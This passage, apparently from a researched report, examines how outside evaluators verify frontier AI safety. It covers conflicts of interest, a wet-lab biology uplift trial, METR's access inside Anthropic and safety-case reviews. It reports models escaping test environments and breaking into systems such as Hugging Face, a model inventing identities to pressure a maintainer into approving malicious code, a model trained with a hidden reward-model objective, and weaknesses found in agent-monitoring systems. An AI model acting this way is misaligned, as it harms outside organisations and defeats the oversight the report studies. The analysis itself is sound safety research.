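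Critics on the political right worry about a different kind of bias. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares evaluators to what it calls the censorship industry, a partisan group of supposedly neutral experts seeking power over technology. It criticises METR for working with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluators are too close to the top companies. Some evaluators have faced criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

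These critics want incompatible things. Giving evaluators government funding and legal powers would address much of Gyges' complaint but strengthen the Foundation for Freedom Online's. Both complaints can still be true, because an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being lenient with the company that gives it access.

### The evaluators' replies

METR replies that it takes no cash from developers and discloses any conflicts it can't remove. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field is small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to assessing their models. That is probably true for now, but it is a better reason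 to hire such people than to have them evaluate their former employers' models.

METR has also contradicted a developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A wholly captured evaluator probably wouldn't have published that disagreement, but METR could still have a milder bias, since it accepted the conclusion that mattered most to the company.

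The terms of access have improved too. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, in which METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. They changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing it.

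Dependence on access can still affect what evaluators choose to write. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the four developers covered. METR stands by its conclusions, and everything in the report may be true. But a regulator or a customer would probably find a comparison very useful, and a company that came last might not take part again.

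None of this measures how biased AI evaluators are. Researchers could copy the bond-rating study by having a developer and a public body each choose an evaluator, then giving both evaluators the same model and the same access. If the developer's evaluator consistently gave more favourable verdicts across many models, that would be good evidence of leniency, even if nobody knew the correct verdicts.

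### Evaluation methods as a public good

A *public good* is something that many people can use at once and is hard to restrict to those who paid for it. A published method for detecting a deceptive model would be one, because any developer could use it without leaving less for its rivals. Suppose the method would cost $20 million to develop and would save each of five developers $8 million. Together they would save $40 million, so the work is worth doing. But any developer that paid for it alone would lose $12 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

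A developer could keep a safety method secret to gain an advantage, but then outsiders couldn't check it and other developers would have to reinvent it. Secrecy also distorts the published record. If five developers try a way of monitoring their models and it works for only one, that one has the most reason to publish. Everyone else may then conclude that the method is reliable.

*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes a related problem, which is that the people who measure AI models work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build them. A developer that tunes its models to a test gains from the better score whether or not the test still measures anything, but everyone who relied on the test is worse off when it stops working.

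Governments usually pay for public goods, which is one reason to have public AI safety institutes. A group of developers could also share the cost, as long as none of them dropped out to use the results for free.

### Do developers want accurate tests anyway?

One argument is that AI developers have strong reasons to pay for accurate tests, because their own failures hurt them through lawsuits, lost customers and attacks on their systems. They bear this harm more directly than a factory whose pollution affects its neighbours, or a bond issuer whose default harms investors. On this view, a lenient evaluator would waste their money. There is some evidence for this, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

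The argument works well for everyday failures. If the accountancy firm's agent leaks client records, the firm will complain or buy from a competitor, and the developer will want to know why. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $3 billion testing programme that removed the risk would therefore be worth the money to society but not to the company.

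A company can also want to know the truth without wanting others to know it. A plant manager in Gujarat could keep an accurate private record of emissions and still buy a false report for the regulator. Similarly, a developer might run excellent private tests but prefer to show outsiders only the flattering results, so this argument is more reassuring about what companies know than about what they publish.

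Insurance could encourage honest testing, since an insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want honest tests before setting a price. But Fortune (2026) notes that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. They would need better evaluations before they could reward companies for using them.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the recent enthusiasm for auditing AI companies is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose control of AI systems, is "to put it generously, nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Since AI might suddenly speed up its own development,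 it is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

An auditor can only check a claim precise enough to be wrong, and Cotra finds companies' safety claims too vague for that. She wants the industry to eventually have shared technical standards. To write them, people would have to agree on how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it, and how well those efforts work. The companies hold most of the evidence on all three. If each company only announces its own judgement that a model is safe, outsiders can accept or reject it, but they can't learn from it or use it to write a standard.

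Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's methods and find out whether they work elsewhere. Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' reports, but the reports seldom contain enough detail to be much use, and private sharing between competitors is socially and legally difficult. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would suffer in a catastrophe but have much less to gain than the companies from moving fast.

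The remaining benefit is that readers would rely less on an evaluator's independence. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to trust its character and look up its donors. If it also publishes the evidence, other scientists can judge whether the verdict follows, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra works at METR, so her own employer would have to pass the test she proposes. Readers would still have to trust evaluators to report truthfully what they saw and not leave out the most awkward parts.

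Her argument doesn't remove the drawbacks of openness, including the security risks and spoiled tests that developers and evaluators already worry about. Companies also have final control over much of the evidence. White (2026), writing to a parliamentary committee as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. METR itself withheld its prompts and code from its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it published an appendix on its methods.

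## What happens when evaluators are given more money, time and access?

Evaluators who get more money, time or access should reach much clearer answers if the main obstacle to verification is developers' unwillingness to pay. If the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, they should find more detail but keep most of the same doubts. Since 2025, a few evaluators have had far more money, time or access than usual, and their findings are the most direct evidence of which obstacle matters more.

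### A $1.9 million laboratory trial

Frontier models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic looked for better evidence. In February 2026, it wrote that it had supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals, and that the results "remain ambiguous" (Anthropic, 2026). It didn't name the trial, but it probably meant one that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial.

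The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to order. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

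The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, running from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Other measures suggested a small benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

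More money could narrow that range. If AI really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. METR (2026) puts the full cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, a figure rarely published for studies of this kind. Even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of people, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, which a frontier developer could afford.

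The money already spent has bought some knowledge. AI looks much more useful to beginners in tests on a screen than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. Anyone who relied on that result would probably have expected a large effect in the laboratory too. METR reports that the laboratory trial surprised most of the biologists and professional forecasters who had predicted its outcome, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk became notably closer together once people had seen the results. But the forecasters also saw each other's answers at that point, which tends to bring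 opinions together whatever the evidence.

The trial's implications for newer models are less clear. Participants often failed at one task because the models gave them wrong DNA sequences, and a better model might not make that mistake. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong, so more practised users might have done better with the same models. The trial also covered only beginners. METR expects that studying whether AI helps teams of experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research.

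METR thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of capable people to run them. This trial took the full attention of four people for over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way.

### Anthropic's "dispositive answers"

Anthropic made its remark about the trial when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions promised stricter protections once a model reached certain levels of dangerous ability. The company found that its models came close to some of these levels without clearly passing them. It concluded that the science of evaluation isn't developed enough to provide "dispositive answers".

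The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Critics of such changes say a company is using its failure to measure a danger as an excuse to promise less. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that seems like a reason for stricter commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later counted Anthropic among four developers that had weakened earlier promises to pause. The company also has some influence over how quickly the science matures, since a $1.9 million trial costs less than 4% as much as a $50 million training run.

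Anthropic replies that it did treat doubt as a reason for caution. In May 2025, when it couldn't tell whether its models had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, it switched on the stricter protections anyway. It says it had difficulty persuading others because "we aren't sure" is a weak argument for asking rivals and governments to act. It adds that one company alone may be unable to meet the requirements for still more capable models, and cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. The new policy also requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

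The reply is convincing about 2025 but less so about why the commitments changed. Anthropic itself cites immature science, a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of acting alone, and better tests would not remove the last two. Anthropic also benefits if people believe that no test could have settled the matter, but people with less to gain, including Cotra at METR, say much the same about the science.

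### A hidden objective and four teams

The best controlled evidence on access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers knew the right answer because they had given the model a secret aim, and they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

Developers often train a model with a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to answers with certain quirks. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

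Three of the teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to draw the objective out through prompts, and used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not uncover the objective.

This is a large difference for something that costs a developer very little money to provide. But only one team in the comparison had restricted access, so luck or skill could explain some of the difference. The search was also easier than a real one because the researchers had put documents describing the errors in the training data. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might not mention that aim. And a team that finds nothing in an ordinary model has no one who can tell it whether it missed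 something.

### METR inside Anthropic

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) could use the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. METR ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR called the result a preliminary assessment.

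METR was meanwhile doing a much deeper study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, without having to publish everything itself.

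The team wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This affects safety because a company whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice a problem with each model. METR's estimates compare the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
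| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Access clearly improved what outsiders know. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that worded the claim with much less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Without this access, the public would have had only the more confident statement. METR could also rule out faster growth in training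 compute as the explanation.

METR couldn't establish what explained the current speed-up. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had made each experiment quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

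nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Anthropic's public benchmark results show a similar change in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit a year later. METR accepts that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, so the two accounts disagree mostly about what has happened since. The evidence that could decide between them is largely confidential.

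The remaining uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold close to the estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle the disagreement. The same estimate would have settled it if the threshold had been 1.2 or 5, so how certain a test's result must be depends partly on where people set the threshold.

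### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledging that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

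Lack of disclosure is only part of the problem. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Full publication would let other scientists test METR's judgement, and some might spot something it missed, but it probably wouldn't turn the estimate of "about twice, or perhaps 1.3 or 3 times" into a precise figure.

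METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This gap had nothing to do with difficult science. People might argue about how to classify some projects, but an evaluator could answer most of the question from a company's computing records.

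METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how conclusions depend on the evidence a company chooses to supply. The February report claimed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but METR (2026) thought its evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A better survey would have cost almost nothing. METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report alone, but accepted it because later tests, including its own, had shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

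For the August report, METR could compare Anthropic's claims about automated research with what its team had seen inside the company. Its review of the misalignment section was much lighter. Jurkovic and colleagues based that review on Anthropic's report alone, as they had agreed to do before the company offered deeper access. Readers therefore learn little from the fact that METR has reviewed a report unless they also know which kind of review it was.

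### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Under the agreements, each assessor instead gets the materials that its project needs.

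Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about *subversion*, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

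Access should help most with the third claim, because it is about the past and OpenAI has records. Apollo could still miss an attempt that a model hid well. The second claim depends on how hard the testers try, and the fourth is partly a prediction about reasoning that nobody has seen yet. Six capable people with four months will probably find better support for all of these claims, but they are unlikely to settle more than one.

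METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and can choose what to investigate within it. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make models safer, but it would be less useful to the public than an independent verdict.

The rules on publication are better than most earlier ones. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't have a finding removed because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. None of the four has had time to report results.

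### Testing before the model is finished

If Hobbhahn is right that a model can do harm before release, a test of the finished product can come too late.

The clearest example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Even a thorough outside evaluation in the last few days before release would have come after OpenAI's agents had attacked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that research models got out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits them for reporting this but points out that outsiders had no way to discover or verify it themselves.

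Apollo Research therefore proposes that outside specialists assess training runs. They would review the sensitive details and publish only their conclusion, so the developer could gain credibility without making its methods public. Developers know their own training far better than any outsider, but detecting schemes isn't their main business. A specialist could also apply what it learned at one company to the others. Apollo accepts that this works only if several developers take part.

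Testing models earlier has its own dangers, since the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each case, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Outside testers can have accidents too. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities during a British AI Security Institute test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. More tests of unfinished models create more chances for such accidents, unless developers and testers also spend more on containment, which is mostly ordinary security engineering.

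Outside scrutiny also helped reveal one of Anthropic's incidents. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, before METR had read anything, staff gathering the material it had requested noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

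### When access does not produce evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an objection to all these arrangements in its title and examines how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. Companies usually describe access by the number of people, weeks and systems involved, but supporting a safety claim requires observations that would probably have been different if the claim were false.

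Suppose the accountancy firm gives an inspector every email its agent sent last year. If no fraudster wrote to the firm that year, the inspector can read them all and still learn little about how the agent treats fraudsters. To find out, the inspector would need to test the agent, which requires permission to use it as well as to read its files. At Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance. That was reasonable for a study of how fast research was moving, but would have been a serious weakness if the study had been about what those models might do.

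Access produces the firmest evidence when evaluators are looking for faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR published these findings in March and October 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, although METR hasn't verified this. The findings don't depend on a theory of safety, because anyone can see that an attack has worked. If the attackers had found nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

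Even an outside evaluator who knew everything a developer knows would still share the developer's doubts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with several weaker claims, two of which are only "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong in the relevant way. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, recognise tests more often than it thinks, or change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic can't rule these out, even though it has more access to its models than any outside evaluator would.

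Although access may not itself be evidence, evaluators can be unable to collect evidence without it. Apollo Research is right that deeper access matters more when models recognise tests, since evaluators then need to look inside the model as well as at its answers. In the experiment with four teams, the one without such access found nothing useful about the hidden aim.

### The pace of releases

The researchers in the laboratory trial had a sound method, enough money and cooperative companies, but by the time they published their results, people were using newer models. Neither limits of knowledge nor limits of incentive fully explain this problem.

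How far a study falls behind depends on two numbers. If it takes L months and the relevant ability doubles every d months, the ability grows during the study by a factor of

2^(L / d).

METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, down from about seven. Biological skills may grow at a different rate, so the figures below only illustrate the size of the problem.

| Study | Length | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
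|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Laboratory sessions in the biology trial | 8 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Biology trial, from first session to publication | Almost 8 months | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |

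Money can shorten some of these delays. Much of the time between the first laboratory session and publication went to analysis and writing, and a permanent team with a tested design could work faster. METR suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models appear. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. But each participant would still need about eight weeks in the laboratory, however large the budget.

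The pace of releases is therefore a third cause of the difficulty. It makes good research go out of date, and can do so even when a company is willing to pay for that research. The pace depends partly on incentives, because companies decide when to release models and could wait for a study to finish. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to a rival, and its own staff may already be using the model. Under the formula, if progress slowed and the doubling time returned to seven months, a four-month assessment would describe models about two-thirds as capable, by this measure, as those available when it ended, instead of less than half.

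METR proposes accepting the delay, running laboratory trials about twice a year and using quick tests for the models in between. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. If a trial showed that an already released model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten its protections. METR acknowledges that this works only if the developer can reverse the release, which it can't do after publishing the model's weights. The plan also assumes that a few months of extra risk are tolerable, and that a quick test that predicted laboratory results for one model will do so for the next.

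## How can a release decision be justified without a definitive test?

Regulators don't have a definitive test for drugs, aircraft or nuclear power stations either. They license all three on incomplete evidence, under rules about what the evidence has to show and who has to produce it. Product tests are only part of that evidence. Regulators can't wait for meltdowns to measure a reactor's safety, so they also examine how the operator designs, maintains and runs it. Frontier AI has few such rules, and drug approval shows what some of them could look like.

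### What replaces proof in drug approval

American regulators approve a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients. They accept chemotherapy drugs that make many patients ill, because untreated cancer is usually worse. The company's claim is *bounded* by the disease, dose and kind of patient named on the label, so approval for adults doesn't cover children.

The company exposes people to the drug in stages. The first trial typically involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly meant to find a tolerable dose. The next involves up to several hundred patients, and the largest trials up to about 3,000. If the drug does serious harm early on, the company can stop while few people have taken it.

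The company also bears the burden of proof, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence falls short. Before a large trial, the company has to define success by writing down the main outcome and the statistical method, so that it can't search the results afterwards for a comparison that favors the drug.

Even a good trial can miss rare harms. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 patients without a case of liver failure show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, up to 1,000 could develop liver failure. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approval, and they can restrict a drug or take it off the market. This can take years. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

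### How much of this a frontier model allows

The preset burden of proof would be the easiest part to copy. Before testing starts, a developer could publish which test results would stop a release. This takes no new science, although choosing a good threshold is hard when nobody knows how test scores relate to harm.

Developers can also release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. A popular model handles more conversations in a day than any drug trial has patients, so evidence builds up fast. But a harmful model can hurt outsiders even at the first stage, whereas a harmful drug in a trial mostly hurts volunteers. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't volunteered for OpenAI's tests. Unlike a drug, a model can also behave differently because it is being tested.

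Surveillance after release could work better for AI models than it does for drugs. Drug regulators depend heavily on doctors and patients to report problems, whereas a developer can log what its model does and switch it off within minutes. These measures don't help if the harm is so large that even one case would be unacceptable, or if the developer has published the model's weights.

A bounded claim is the hardest part to copy for a general chatbot, because anyone can ask it for almost anything. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but they are trained professionals who are accountable for the decision. An AI developer can narrow its claim by selling an agent that only does tax work, or by reserving dangerous subjects for vetted users, but it gives up some of the generality that makes the model valuable.

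### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The accountancy firm could build a small safety case for its agent in four steps.

1. *State the claim.* Over the next three months, the agent will disclose a client record to an outsider in response to fewer than 1 in 5,000 emails.
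2. *Set out the argument.* Every email is either ordinary or fraudulent. If leaks are very rare with ordinary email, and fraudulent email is both uncommon and usually unsuccessful, then leaks are rare overall.
3. *Attach the evidence.* The firm replays 30,000 ordinary emails and stages 300 frauds, and the agent leaks nothing. Its records suggest that about 1% of its email is fraudulent.
4. *Find the weakest assumption.* The firm asks which step, if wrong, would do the most damage to the claim.

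| Kind of email | Share of all email | Leak rate the tests support | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Fraudulent | 1% | Below 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All email | 100% | | About 1 in 5,000 |

Each of the two test results carries 95% confidence, so the firm can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

The weakest assumption is that real fraudsters will behave like the staged ones. Suppose a fraudster finds a wording that works half the time and sends it so often that fraud rises to 2% of email. The agent would then leak in response to about 1 email in 200, or 25 times the claimed limit. Replaying more email wouldn't reveal this problem.

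The firm could instead change the system so that a member of staff must approve every reply to an address that isn't on file. The case would then no longer depend on the agent recognising strangers, but it would still depend on staff reading what they approve and on no fraudster having taken over a client's account. If the firm writes both assumptions into the case, the partners will know what they are relying on when they decide to release the agent, though that decision could still be wrong. The firm can also decide in advance to suspend the agent after the first leak.

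### How published cases have fared under review

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do so, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked both. Six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

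The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but found that it didn't define "severe harm" or say whether "the model" included its tools and memory. They also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved concealment. The Knight loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike crash caused losses well above it and shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls.

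The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or had written it purely as research, which would make some of the gaps more forgivable.

Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, partly because its reviewer, METR, had more information. Anthropic argued that the risk of the model sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften objections. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning behind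 three of the four main supporting claims. It was uncertain about one of these claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. It also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence made up for weak testing before release, much as monitoring a drug after approval can make up for a weak trial. A reviewer could reasonably use it in March, but Anthropic couldn't have used it to justify the release in February.

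Better writing would have fixed several of these faults. Google DeepMind could have defined severe harm in a paragraph. METR noted that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous aims. METR rated this a minor issue, but a drug company that left out the equivalent would have trouble getting its trial accepted. Other faults need better science, because neither company could show that its model hadn't hidden abilities during testing, or that good behaviour in staged tests would carry over to real work.

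### Who has to prove what

When evidence is this incomplete, the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. An ambiguous result stops the release if the developer has to show that its model is safe, but allows it if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers who rely on evaluations should publish and justify every assumption behind those evaluations, for example that they have considered all the routes to harm and brought out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the experts weren't convinced. But Barnett and Thiergart also say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify some of these assumptions for a model that acts on its own initiative, so applying their rule strictly today would amount to a halt on frontier development.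 People who want a halt should argue for it openly and not present it as a paperwork requirement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a looser standard for the whole industry. A developer whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability should make a "strong argument" that the model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had reached that level, or which protections would be enough. Anthropic is being honest about the science, and the looser standard avoids tying a safety decision to a test that every new model passes. But it also lets a developer decide what counts as a strong argument after seeing its model's results. Anthropic recognises this problem and thinks third parties should eventually judge which arguments are adequate.

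### Restricting or slowing deployment

If no method can establish that a model is safe, more testing won't justify a release in which failure would be catastrophic. The sensible response is to limit what the model can reach, who can use it, or how fast developers build more capable models. A proof about the software around the model may help enforce such limits.

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to do this. Under the EU's AI Act, it has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, about as much as it would lose by delaying a new model for 15 weeks. A fine that large could change the company's behaviour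 if it thought the Commission was likely to impose one.

But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. According to TNW, some lawyers argue that this exemption means the Act doesn't cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Restricting sales would do little about a model that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

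Amodei wants American regulators to have similar powers, but to use them before release. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and says the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The comparison supports a licensing body, but that body would still need standards, and aviation regulators can base theirs on well-understood physics.

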